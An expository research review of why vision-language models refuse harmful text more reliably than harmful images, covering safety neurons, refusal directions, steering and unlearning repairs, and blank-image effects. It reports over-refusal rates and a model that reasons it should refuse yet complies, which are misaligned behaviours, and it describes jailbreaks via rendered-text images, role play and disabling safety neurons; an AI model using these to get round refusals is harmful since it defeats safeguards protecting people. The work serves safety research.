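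Li and colleagues then switched off all the neurons in one group at a time. Switching off the text neurons lowered the refusal rate for direct harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points, while switching off the visual neurons changed it by about 1 point. Switching off the text neurons hardly changed scores on a general knowledge test in the seven models tested. InternVL3.5-8B refused an average of 88.3% of direct requests over the eight image conditions. That rate fell to 45.2% without its 82 text neurons and was 88.9% without its five visual neurons.

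Switching off the text neurons also lowered refusal by an average of 20 points when the typed query was neutral and the image showed a harmful scene. Switching off the visual neurons had no consistent effect and slightly raised refusal in most models. Li and colleagues had found the text neurons using only text, so their effect on pictures suggests that models refuse harmful text and harmful images partly through the same mechanism.

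The search with pictures may have confirmed so few neurons because each neuron contributes less when the harm is in a picture. Li and colleagues tested neurons individually, so a hundred neurons with small effects could all fail the test even if their combined effect was large. The search would then find almost nothing even in a model that reliably refuses harmful pictures. Gemma-4-31B may be an example, since it refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures in ViSafe-Detect but had no confirmed visual neurons. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had none either, but it refused only 5.7% of those pictures, so there was little refusal to trace.

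The few visual neurons the search confirmed seem to be specific to the image collection used to find them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off the only confirmed visual neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on other ViSafe-Detect pictures but did not lower it on ViSafe-Eval. Li and colleagues suspect that such neurons respond to visual features common in their source images. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful source images.

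The search measured how a response begins, so the text neurons it found may produce stock phrases such as "I cannot" but play little part in the decision to refuse. In Qwen3.5-9B, switching off these neurons reduced stock refusal phrases about eleven times as much as it reduced actual refusals, as judged by GPT-4o, so the model mostly went on refusing in other words. In eight of the ten models, the effect on actual refusals was larger relative to the effect on phrasing.

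### Shared neurons in other studies

Shi and colleagues defined safety neurons more loosely and got nearly the opposite result on Qwen3-VL-8B, which both teams tested. Li and colleagues confirmed 92 text neurons and three visual ones in that model, whereas Shi's team found that the safety neurons for image-based and text-based harm overlapped by around 70–80%. Shi's team took the 3% of neurons in each layer that responded most strongly to harmful requests and excluded those that also responded strongly to harmless requests. They didn't require each neuron to affect refusal on its own.

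When the researchers switched off the neurons as a group, the attack success rate rose from 30.7% to 51.2% for harm in images and from 19.6% to 58.4% for harm in text. Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect on the rate for text and slightly lowered it for images. So some neurons in this model do matter for harm in images, but researchers detected their effect only by testing many together.

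*SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to look for safety neurons common to text, images and sound in two models that also accept audio. Switching these neurons off raised the average attack success rate from 29.1% to 45.2% in one model and from 27.7% to 46.5% in the other, while switching off random neurons raised it by about 1 percentage point or less. The two papers share several authors, so their findings are not fully independent.

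These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' if refusing pictures depends on many neurons that each contribute a little, some of which are also used to refuse text. But the two kinds of refusal don't share all their neurons. When Shi and colleagues retrained only the neurons they had found with text-based harm, the attack success rate for image-based harm fell by 45%, less than when they retrained the neurons for images.

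### Five directions against fifty

Li and colleagues also looked at directions in the models' activations. Each direction combines many neurons, so it can reveal a mechanism that no single neuron does. They found the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, removed increasing numbers of them and measured how much less often the models refused. They conclude that five directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50.

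For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The drops in refusal, in percentage points, were:

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |

The raw drop for pictures grows from 30 points with one direction to 53 with fifty, but much of that growth also occurs with random directions. After subtracting the drop from random directions, 25 points remain with one direction and 28 with fifty. A single direction therefore accounts for most of the remaining drop in this model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that visual safety needs at least 50. The drop for pictures also kept growing in three other models. It grew most in Qwen3-VL-2B, from 7 points with five directions to 42 with fifty. Li and colleagues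 give no random control for those three models.

The figure of five for text is also less informative than it sounds, because removing those directions lowered refusal by only 5 points in a model that refuses most harmful text. They therefore capture a small part of what makes it refuse. Li and colleagues caution that the test does not show that all visual safety mechanisms are diffuse.

Even if visual safety turns out to be diffuse, it is not necessarily weak. *SafeNeuron* (2026) treats the concentration of safety in a few neurons as a flaw, because an attacker who can edit the model has to disable only those few. It introduces a method that trains models to spread safety across the network.

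### Joint training and model size

Li and colleagues classify six of their models as adapted (vision was attached to a text model) and four as natively multimodal (trained jointly on text and images). Under the neutral query, the adapted models refused an average of 68% of the harmful pictures and 87% of the rendered texts, while the native ones refused 61% and 89%. The gap was wider in the native models, although joint training might be expected to narrow it. The native models also had many text safety neurons and few visual ones.

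The native models varied widely in how many pictures they refused. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% and Gemma-4-31B refused 89.1%, about as many as the best adapted models. The two models with low rates both reason at length before answering. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 10.4% of the pictures, and the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B refused 50.8%, although it refused 93.9% of the rendered texts. Four models are too few to isolate the effect of joint training, especially as they differ in their safety training, but the results suggest that joint training alone does not close the gap.

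Size doesn't explain much of the variation either. The three Qwen3-VL models refused 56.3% of the pictures at 2 billion parameters, 89.2% at 8 billion and 88.7% at 32 billion, so refusal didn't improve beyond 8 billion. The largest commercial models might behave differently. Researchers outside the companies can't inspect the neurons of commercial models, but they can measure refusal, and Zhang and colleagues did so for two of the smaller ones. Adding an image lowered refusal from 83.0% to 57.0% in GPT-5.4-mini and from 69.0% to 46.9% in Gemini-3-Flash.

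## Carrying refusal from text to images

Researchers can partly extend the safety a model learned from text to images. Harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful pictures with matching requests, so several teams have looked for methods that need only text. The best of these make models refuse far more harmful images, but they can also make models refuse harmless requests, and one fails on kinds of images that weren't in the first tests. When a model fails on one form of request, training it on that form has worked very well.

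### How an image moves the activations

Xu and colleagues measured how much refusal carries over from text to images without any repair. They collected 20,531 images of things like guns, knives and pornography, and had a VLM write a caption for each. They asked three open VLMs to describe the harmful content in either the image or the caption. LLaVA-1.6 responded safely to 51.9% of the gun captions but only 2.0% of the gun pictures. Its underlying language model, tested alone, responded safely to 52.5% of the captions. Adding vision therefore left the model's refusal of text intact, but that refusal hardly extended to pictures.

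To look for the cause, Xu and colleagues identified the layers where words of apology suddenly become more likely as the next word, and found that the model's attention to the harmful words peaks there. In those layers, the activations for a picture and its caption were not very similar. The picture seems to be represented in a form that doesn't trigger refusal in those layers. When the researchers added the caption's average activation to the picture's, the model responded safely more often. But this also gives the model the content of the caption, so it may have been reacting to the added text.

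They then trained a VLM to bring its activations for each picture closer to those for the picture's caption. It responded safely to about 21% of harmful images, averaged over seven categories, compared with less than 1% for LLaVA-1.6. The underlying language model responded safely to only about 34% of the captions, so even perfect transfer would have left most of the harmful images unrefused.

In 2025, Liu, Shang and colleagues at Amazon tested 1,110 harmful typed requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model didn't need in order to answer (*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*). LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests with the picture and 1.9% without it. The model could read the harmful words both times, so failure to recognise a harmful picture cannot explain the difference.

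The team plotted the model's final activations and found that inputs with an image formed a separate cluster from inputs without one. They call this representation shift: an image moves the activations out of the region where the language model learned to refuse. To reverse it, they changed the activations while the model was running, without any training:

*h*\* = *h*ₒ + α(*h*ₜ − *h*꜀)

Here *h*ₒ is the activation for the request with its picture, *h*ₜ for the request alone, and *h*꜀ for the request with a meaningless picture. The difference in brackets estimates how far and in which direction to move the activation to undo the effect of having an image at all. α sets the strength of the correction, and a value of 1 generally worked well.

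This correction reduced LLaVA's rate of unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%. The model's scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by about two points each. Stronger corrections sometimes reduced unsafe answers further but often made the model less useful.

The formula also shows why this result is only weak evidence about harmful images. If the image is irrelevant to the request, *h*ₒ and *h*꜀ should be nearly equal, so with α = 1 the corrected activation is close to *h*ₜ. The correction then has much the same effect as deleting the image. The result shows that refusal learned from text can still work when an image is present, but not that the model can refuse when the harm is in the image. The team's benchmarks also don't measure over-refusal.

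### A refusal score in two dimensions

The refusal direction makes the idea of a shift more precise. Researchers usually compute it from text, as the difference between the model's mean activation for harmful requests and its mean activation for harmless ones:

*d* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

Some keep only the harmful requests the model refused and the harmless ones it answered. Dividing *d* by its length gives a direction *u* of length 1. The refusal score of any activation *h* is then *h* · *u*, which measures how far *h* lies along that direction.

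This example uses two numbers per activation, though real activations contain thousands. Suppose the mean activation is (0, 0) for harmless text and (3, 4) for harmful text. Then *d* = (3, 4), its length is 5, and *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The harmless mean scores 0 and the harmful mean scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 2.5, and that attaching an image adds the same offset to every activation.

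| Offset from the image | Score of harmless request | Score of harmful request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | Refuses only the harmful request |
| (−4, −2) | −4 | 1 | Answers both |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 9 | Refuses both |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | Refuses only the harmful request |

In the second row, the harmful request moves from (3, 4) to (−1, 2), and its score falls to 1. Re-centring corrects this by subtracting an estimate of the offset, which a researcher gets by averaging the model's activations on images with no meaningful content. Subtracting (−4, −2) returns the request to (3, 4) and its score to 5. The same procedure corrects the third row, where the image makes the model refuse everything.

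In the last row, the offset is at a right angle to the refusal direction, so a plot would show the inputs with images in a separate cluster even though refusal wouldn't change. The separate clusters that Liu and colleagues at Amazon found are therefore weak evidence that the shift causes unsafe answers. The drop in unsafe answers after the correction is better evidence.

Re-centring removes only the offset that all images share. A harmful picture may also produce a weaker signal than harmful text, for example (1.2, 1.6) instead of (3, 4) before the offset is added. After perfect re-centring its score is 2, and the model still answers.

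### Steering with a direction learned from text

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* introduces MARS, a method that uses re-centring to determine when to strengthen refusal. MARS requires no harmful images or retraining.

MARS first computes a refusal direction from harmful and harmless text. It then estimates the image offset from randomly coloured images and subtracts it from the activation of each new input. MARS intervenes only if the resulting score is positive, in which case it pushes the original activation towards refusal. The size of the push is the distance from the re-centred activation to the nearer of the two text means, so an input that closely resembles harmless text gets only a small push. MARS acts at a single layer, and only while the model generates the first token of its response, because that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

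The main test asked five recent open VLMs to caption harmful and safe images:

| Model | Harmful images refused, before and after | Safe images refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

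Re-centring kept over-refusal down. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images and InternVL refused 63.9%. Images tended to score high on the refusal direction whether or not they were harmful, as in the third row of the example, so MARS pushed nearly all of them towards refusal.

This seems to contradict the Amazon account, in which images move activations away from refusal. The two teams studied different models, and the direction of the offset may vary by model and layer. A high score at one layer also doesn't guarantee refusal, because later layers can still change the outcome. Without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of safe images, although their activations aligned with the refusal direction. The fixed threshold in the example is therefore a simplification.

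MARS also raised refusal on videos, although its data included none. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on harmful video requests rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. The captioning and video tests both counted stock refusal phrases, so they didn't measure whether the remaining responses were harmful.

Four of the five models' scores on two general tests of questions about images stayed the same or rose slightly, but Qwen3.5's fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on one test and from 35.6% to 24.5% on the other. The paper describes this as modest over-refusal, but a user who asks ordinary questions about pictures would probably notice a loss of that size. Qwen3.5 refused almost none of the safe images in the captioning test, so a low over-refusal rate on one set of harmless inputs doesn't guarantee a low rate on others.

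### Unlearning harmful text

Another repair is unlearning, which further trains the language model itself to make certain outputs less likely. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tried this on two LLaVA models using only text. They reasoned that because these models convert images into the language model's own form of input, a language model that no longer produces harmful answers should not produce them in response to images either.

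Their training minimised a loss with three parts:

*L* = −0.5 *L*(harmful answer) + *L*(refusal) + *L*(change on harmless requests)

Each of the first two terms is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the given answer. Because the first term has a minus sign, training on it makes harmful answers less likely, while the second term makes refusals more likely. The third term penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on harmless requests. Training changed only the language model, not the vision encoder or projector.

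On a set of attacks that combined pictures and text, LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate fell from 75.7% to 7.5%, as measured with Llama Guard, a model that labels responses as safe or unsafe. On a second set it fell from 37.5% to 1.8%. The rate also fell below 8% on both sets when every response without a stock refusal phrase was counted as a success. The model answered ordinary questions about pictures as accurately as before.

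These results held up two years later, but only on familiar attacks. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the text-only unlearning on LLaVA-1.5 and two other older VLMs that feed pictures into the language model differently. All three had attack success rates below 5% on the FigStep images. The researchers then made 90 new images of rendered text on the topics the models had unlearned, using 11 styles that included role play, academic framing and several languages. On these images, 58–69% of responses contained no refusal phrase, and Llama Guard labelled 16–39% as unsafe.

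The two measures differ so much because both are flawed. Checking for refusals overcounts harmful responses, because an unlearned model sometimes produces repetitive or broken text that contains no refusal but is useless. Llama Guard undercounts them. When three people judged a sample of the responses, they found that it had missed 74% of the unsafe ones from unlearned models. Balaji and colleagues' conclusion that most of the unlearned behaviour comes back relies on the less demanding measure. The Llama Guard figures are lower, but still too high for a model that is supposed to have lost the behaviour.

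It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from the pictures. The new images use different phrasing from FigStep's, and the experiment didn't include typed versions of the same 90 requests. Role play and academic framing get past refusal in plain text too, so the unlearning may have been too shallow to withstand any rephrasing.

Balaji and colleagues had more success when they restricted unlearning to the parts of the language model that most strongly connect text and images. They used a small set of image examples to find these parts, but didn't train on them. Llama Guard then labelled none of the responses to the 90 images as unsafe. But the share of responses without a refusal phrase depended on how many parts they changed. For one model, it was 3.8% when they changed half of the parts and 98.1% when they changed a tenth. They chose the best setting for each model after seeing these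 kinds of results, so the method may do less well on new attacks.

Their other results suggest that a model can learn to refuse harmful pictures without representing them as it represents text. After text-only unlearning, LLaVA's attack success rate on FigStep fell from 86% to 1%, but its internal representations of harmful pictures hardly changed. Making a model represent pictures more like text is therefore not the only way to extend refusal to them.

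### Training on the form that fails

In the experiments so far, the model always answered in text. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested a different form of output, visual grounding, in which the model marks something in a picture with a point or a box. Software agents use visual grounding to decide where to click, and robots use it to decide what to pick up, so a harmful answer can lead directly to a harmful action.

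The researchers built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair use the same picture and ask the same question, such as which object in a room somebody could use to injure a person nearby, but one asks for an answer in words and the other for a point or a box on the picture. They tested five vision-language models on these pairs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every model refused less often when it had to mark the picture. The average gap in refusal rates was between 31 and 59 percentage points, depending on the kind of harm.

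Failure to understand the pictures is an unlikely explanation, because the pictures and questions were the same. One model, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On requests that called for a social stereotype, 64.5% of the time it reasoned that it should refuse, but it marked a target in its final answer more than 99% of the time. This is clear evidence that a model can recognise harm and comply anyway.

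Instructions to refuse dangerous requests helped some models but didn't close the gap. Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models on at most a few hundred refusals, mainly of requests to mark a picture. They added harmless requests to limit over-refusal and ordinary grounding exercises to preserve the models' grounding skill. Refusal of harmful grounding requests rose by 77–95 points on two benchmarks, VLSU (the source of the rooftop example) and one covering social stereotypes. It also rose by 64–85 points on a robot-safety benchmark, which tests a kind of harm that was absent from the training.

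To find out which examples mattered, the researchers trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on different mixtures. The first two columns show refusal of harmful VLSU requests, and the last shows over-refusal on a separate set of harmless requests:

| Safety examples in training | Harmful requests to mark a picture | Harmful questions answered in words | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
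| Questions only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Requests to mark a picture only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |

After learning to refuse questions, the model refused requests to mark pictures less often than before. This may be because the training still included ordinary grounding exercises, which rewarded the model for always returning a box. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the questions-only mixture had 20 refusals and the marking-only mixture had 100. But those 20 were enough to improve refusal of questions, so the small number alone probably doesn't explain why refusal didn't carry over to marking.

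Training only on requests to mark pictures improved both forms but made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests. The harmless examples also had to match the failing form. When the researchers removed all the harmless examples, the model refused every harmless request to mark a picture on the stereotype benchmark.

Shayegani and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from plain text. Before training, harmful requests lay closer to the harmless text when they asked the model to mark a picture than when they were posed as questions. After training, the harmful marking requests had moved towards the harmful text, while harmless requests stayed where they were. Training on the form of request where refusal had failed therefore seems to connect it to a refusal mechanism the model already had, which fits the neuron results.

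### Does image data add anything?

Chakraborty and colleagues recommended text-only unlearning, and also claimed that adding images brought no benefit and took about six times as much computing time. In their experiment, attack success rates against LLaVA-1.5 on the two sets of attacks were 7.5% and 1.8% after text-only unlearning, compared with 28.5% and 21.0% after unlearning with images and text.

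However, the image version used just FigStep, a small dataset that contains only rendered text, while the text version used a broader collection of harmful requests and answers. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the image dataset's poor coverage, and their figures support this. When they trained the same model on a more varied set of image attacks, using ordinary examples of refusal instead of unlearning, the rates were 7.9% and 6.8%. The second rate needs some caution because the training and test attacks came from the same larger collection. Still, the experiment shows that broad text data beats narrow image data, but it doesn't show that images add nothing.

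Xu and colleagues report that their method, which moves pictures closer to captions, did better than "textual unlearning", but the version they name is the one that Chakraborty and colleagues trained on FigStep images. The comparison therefore doesn't show that their method works better than unlearning from text alone.

The later studies also used harder tests. The 2024 tests used two sets of known attacks, while Balaji and colleagues deliberately varied the style of the rendered text. Shayegani and colleagues changed the form of the answer, which text-only unlearning was never designed to cover. Their study, which shares three researchers with the 2024 paper, found that training examples in the failing form were essential. This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 paper's claim, because all the training examples that differed in form still came with pictures. The questions-only mixture had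 no examples of refusing to draw a box.

The choice of model may matter too. The LLaVA models of 2023 and 2024 refused few harmful requests to begin with, so almost any broad safety training would have improved them. Newer models such as Qwen3-VL already refuse most harmful questions about pictures when they answer in words, and their remaining failures are more specific.

Training on image data also doesn't guarantee a better result. The MARS experiments included Self-Aware Safety Augmentation, a method that trains a safety classifier on images and text. With Gemma 3, this method refused 90.0% of harmful images but also 71.1% of safe ones, while MARS refused 43.3% of harmful images and 1.3% of safe ones. With Qwen3-VL, MARS refused 78.5% of harmful images and the classifier method refused 20.1%, while both refused safe images at about the same rate.

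None of these experiments trained the same current model separately on equally broad sets of harmful text and harmful images, using the same method, and then tested it on unfamiliar attacks. That comparison would show whether training on images improves refusal in ways that training on text cannot. It would also need to include harmless requests in every format tested, because several of these repairs achieved much of their safety by making models refuse too much.

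## Refusals caused by attaching a blank image

When researchers compare a typed request with a picture version, they also change whether the model receives an image, which alone can affect whether it refuses. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to harmless typed requests. Three of the four commercial models they tested then refused many more of the requests that sounded alarming. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused 63% of one set with the blank image and 12% without it.

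This is the opposite of the usual finding that pictures weaken refusal. But the blank image had no effect on some open models, and it made two older ones answer more harmful requests. A comparison between text and images can therefore be wrong in either direction if it has no blank-image control.

### One request, two versions

Zhang and colleagues sent each request to a model twice, once alone and once with a blank image. The typed text stated the whole request and was identical in both versions. Within each condition, all the requests came with the same image file, so the image couldn't give the model information about a particular request. The researchers added no filters or other defences.

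GPT-5-mini labelled the responses as refusals or answers. The researchers compared each request with and without the image and counted how many outcomes changed. If *b* of *n* requests gained a refusal and *c* lost one, the refusal rate changed by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. If the image had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely. In one test of an open model, 32 of 100 requests gained a refusal and none lost one. The probability that all 32 changes would go in the same direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)³², or about one in two billion.

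Models can respond differently to the same request between runs, so the researchers collected both versions in the same session. They also repeated the test on three models with the two versions shuffled together, and the effects were within 4 percentage points of those in the matching original runs.

### Neutral, borderline and topic-matched requests

The researchers used three sets of 100 harmless requests. The neutral set contained ordinary instructions, and the topic-matched set contained requests on the same topics as a collection of harmful ones. The borderline set came from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of safe requests that models tend to refuse. A shop owner's question about common shoplifting methods is this kind of request.

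Cui and colleagues built the benchmark by having a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five safe ones that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether the rewrites were safe. The borderline set came from a hard subset of about 1,000 requests, each refused by at least three leading models.

| Model | Neutral requests refused, without and with the blank image | Borderline | Topic-matched |
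|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

Claude and GPT-4o mini did not become more cautious about neutral requests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the image shifts the threshold for refusal, so models refuse requests near it that they would otherwise answer. Adding the same small push towards refusal to every request would have this effect. Flash-Lite fits this explanation less well because it also refused more neutral requests. The small drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the borderline set could easily be chance.

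The borderline figures come from requests that models find unusually hard to judge, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would get an unnecessary refusal. A few of these requests may also be harmful, since the vote on safety was imperfect. But that wouldn't explain why a model refuses the same text more often when it comes with a blank image.

The first borderline set was also unrepresentative. It covered only deception and harassment because the researchers had taken the first 100 requests from a file sorted by category. They reran the test on the three affected models with 30 requests from each of the benchmark's ten categories. Refusal rates rose by 52.3 percentage points for Claude, 36.3 for GPT-4o mini and 34.7 for Flash-Lite. They rose in every category for every model, and 26 of the 30 increases remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.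 Claude's largest increase was on deception (80 points), and Flash-Lite's was on sexual content (57 points).

When Gemini 2.5 Pro also rescored the responses from the rerun, the increases were 57.0, 34.0 and 34.7 points. An AI judge might still count some answers to image inputs as refusals because of their style. In an earlier set of 100 responses labelled by a person, GPT-5-mini overcounted refusals by 3.8 points more when the input included an image. Because the sample was small, the true difference could be as high as 16 points. A 16-point error could not explain Claude's result, but it could account for much of Flash-Lite's 23-point increase on the first borderline set.

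### Testing other explanations

The models might have reacted to something peculiar about a blank image, so the researchers also tried a line drawing of a rabbit. Claude refused 58% of the borderline requests with the drawing and 64% with the blank image in the same session. GPT-4o mini refused 44% with the drawing and 43% with the blank image. The choice of image made a large difference for Flash-Lite, which refused 63% with the drawing but only 34% with the blank image.

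The researchers then used a system message to tell each model to disregard the blank image because it was a placeholder with no information about the request. Refusal rates fell from 64% to 52% for Claude, from 43% to 36% for GPT-4o mini and from 34% to 28% for Flash-Lite. All three still refused at least twice as often as they did without an image.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not reacted to the blank image alone, refused 47% of the requests when the image came with this system message. To find out why, the researchers tested the model without any image. It refused 14% of the requests with no system message and 24% with a message that only asked it to respond to the text. When the message also described any attached file as an uninformative placeholder, the model refused 40%. Replacing "file" with "image" made almost no difference (39%). The model seems to react to a statement about an attachment,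 even when nothing is attached. It may treat the statement as preparation for a trick, but the experiment doesn't test that.

In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the image itself clearly matters. The system message was the same and mentioned an image in both versions, but attaching one raised the refusal rate from 59% to 79%. The model refused 20 more requests and still refused every request it had refused without the image.

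Images also make the input longer, so the researchers tested whether length explains the effect by comparing blank images with irrelevant typed filler of about the same token length. With neither added, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 54% of the borderline requests. Adding a blank image of about 2,300 tokens raised refusals to 86%, while adding about as much filler left them at 54%. Smaller amounts of filler slightly lowered refusals, though those drops could be due to chance.

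Finally, the refusals might come from a commercial provider's filter that reacts to attachments, rather than from the model. The researchers therefore tested an open model, Gemma 3 12B, both through Amazon's cloud service and on their own machines. The blank image raised the refusal rate by 7 points in both setups. This increase is too small to rule out that filters contribute to the much larger increases in the commercial models. A provider's filter can also produce empty responses, which the scoring counted as refusals.

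### Open models that react differently

The best evidence that the model alone can cause the effect comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers ran on their own machines without any filter. They studied it more closely because it had reacted most strongly in a scan of five open models, so the first result could have been partly luck. But the effect was 28 to 32 points in all three separate runs.

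The other open models reacted very differently:

| Model | Borderline harmless requests refused, without and with the blank image | Attack success rate on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| Pixtral 12B | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% → 2% | 37% → 76% |

InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral showed no clear change on the harmless requests. Qwen3-VL differed from Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen's developers changed the vision encoder, the training data and the safety training between those releases, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

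Attaching a blank image made Pixtral and LLaVA much more likely to answer harmful requests. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that a blank image raised the success rate of attacks on LLaVA by about 28 points on another collection of requests.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that images move the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless text in two models, and that even blank images do this to some extent. They conclude that the model mistakes harmful requests for safe ones. Wei and colleagues found that the harmful requests the model answered formed a group separate from both harmless requests and the harmful requests it refused. The answers also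 often contained safety warnings. They conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Wei and colleagues' explanation seems more plausible for a blank image, since the harmful words are still in the typed text, but both teams worked with older models.

### What the extra refusals prevent

A model that refuses more borderline requests should also refuse more harmful ones. To test this, Zhang and colleagues attached the blank image to 100 harmful requests from OR-Bench. The attack success rate fell from 18% to 0% for Claude, from 11% to 5% for Flash-Lite and from 6% to 1% for GPT-4o mini. It barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash (14% to 13%). GPT-4o mini's 5-point drop could be chance, since so few attacks succeeded to begin with.

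The researchers give a formula for how bad a harmful answer must be, compared with an unnecessary refusal, for the blank image to do more good than harm:

*k* = ((1 − π)/π) × (rise in harmless refusals / fall in attack success)

Here π is the share of harmful requests. For Claude, the second factor is 51/18, or about 2.8. If 1% of requests are harmful, the first factor is 99, and a harmful answer must be at least 280 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. If 10% are harmful, *k* falls to 26.

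The 1% example probably overstates how often harmless requests would be refused. The formula applies the rise in refusals of borderline requests to all harmless requests, although Claude's refusal rate for neutral ones didn't change. Counting only sensitive requests makes more sense, and a larger share of those are likely to be harmful.

The blank image barely helped Qwen3-VL-8B on the OR-Bench requests because the model had answered only 2% of the harmful ones without it. On another collection of harmful requests, the image lowered the attack success rate from 17% to 7%. When the researchers disguised these requests as computer code, the rate rose from 63% to 73% with the image, although the increase could be due to chance.

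### Attachment as a warning sign

It could be reasonable for a model to be more cautious when a request comes with an image. If people with harmful aims attach images more often, an attachment is evidence of risk. Suppose that this tendency doesn't depend on the wording of the request. Then, by Bayes' rule:

odds of harm with an image = odds of harm from the text × P(image | harmful)/P(image | harmless)

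If harmful requests are twice as likely as harmless ones to come with an image, then an attached image doubles the odds that a request is harmful. For a neutral request, the probability of harm might rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and the model should still answer. For a borderline request, it might rise from 25% to 40%, which could be enough to justify a refusal. Claude and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern.

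Zhang and colleagues reply that a model following this rule should react the same way to every uninformative image. But Flash-Lite refused 22 more of the 100 requests with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate was 16 percentage points higher with a large white image than with a small one. An image of a caption about a mountain landscape raised the refusal rate by 28 points for Claude and 30 for Flash-Lite, compared with a blank image of the same size.

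The caption is the weakest of these examples because attackers put harmful requests in images as text, so there is some reason for a model to refuse more often when an image contains writing. Refusing because of an image's colour or size is harder to justify, but the colour effect was clear only in Flash-Lite and the size effect only in Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate stayed within an 8-point range across ten different images, which is compatible with a simple rule based on whether an image is attached.

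These results show that several models don't treat an attached image as a clear sign of risk. Attachment could still be related to risk, because a model can respond crudely to a signal that is useful on average. To find out, a provider would have to compare how often harmful and harmless requests in its own traffic include images.

### Adding a blank-image control

The difference in refusal between a typed request and a version with a meaningful image has two parts:

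(meaningful image − text alone) = (blank image − text alone) + (meaningful image − blank image)

An image can affect refusal both by being attached and through its content. In Li and colleagues' neuron experiment, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful requests as text alone, 95.6% with a blank white image and 88.1% with an image that repeated the request as rendered text. Attaching an image therefore raised refusal by 10 points, and the rendered text lowered it by 7.5. Without the blank image for comparison, the rendered text would seem to have raised refusal by 2.5 points.

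Averages over several models can hide the effect of attaching a blank image. The ten models Li and colleagues tested refused an average of 92.6% of the harmful requests without an image and 92.5% with a blank one. But the changes for individual models ranged from a 7.4-point drop for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to the 10-point rise for Qwen3-VL-2B, so each model needs its own control.

This also affects how to read the earlier comparisons between text and images. In the FigStep experiment, moving a reworded request into an image raised LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate by 32 points. Zhang and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter version's rate by 39 points just by attaching a blank image. The requests and scoring differed, so the two figures can't be subtracted, but attachment may explain much of the FigStep result for that model. If Claude Haiku 4.5 instead becomes more cautious when an image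 is attached, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 does, its 30-point gap between visual and text attacks understates the effect of the visual content.

Tests of over-refusal have usually varied the content of the image. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) always asks the model to describe the image and varies the instruction written in it. Each of the 296 harmless items in Liu and colleagues' CSR-Bench pairs a request with an image chosen for that request. Neither benchmark separates the effect of attaching an image from the effect of its content.

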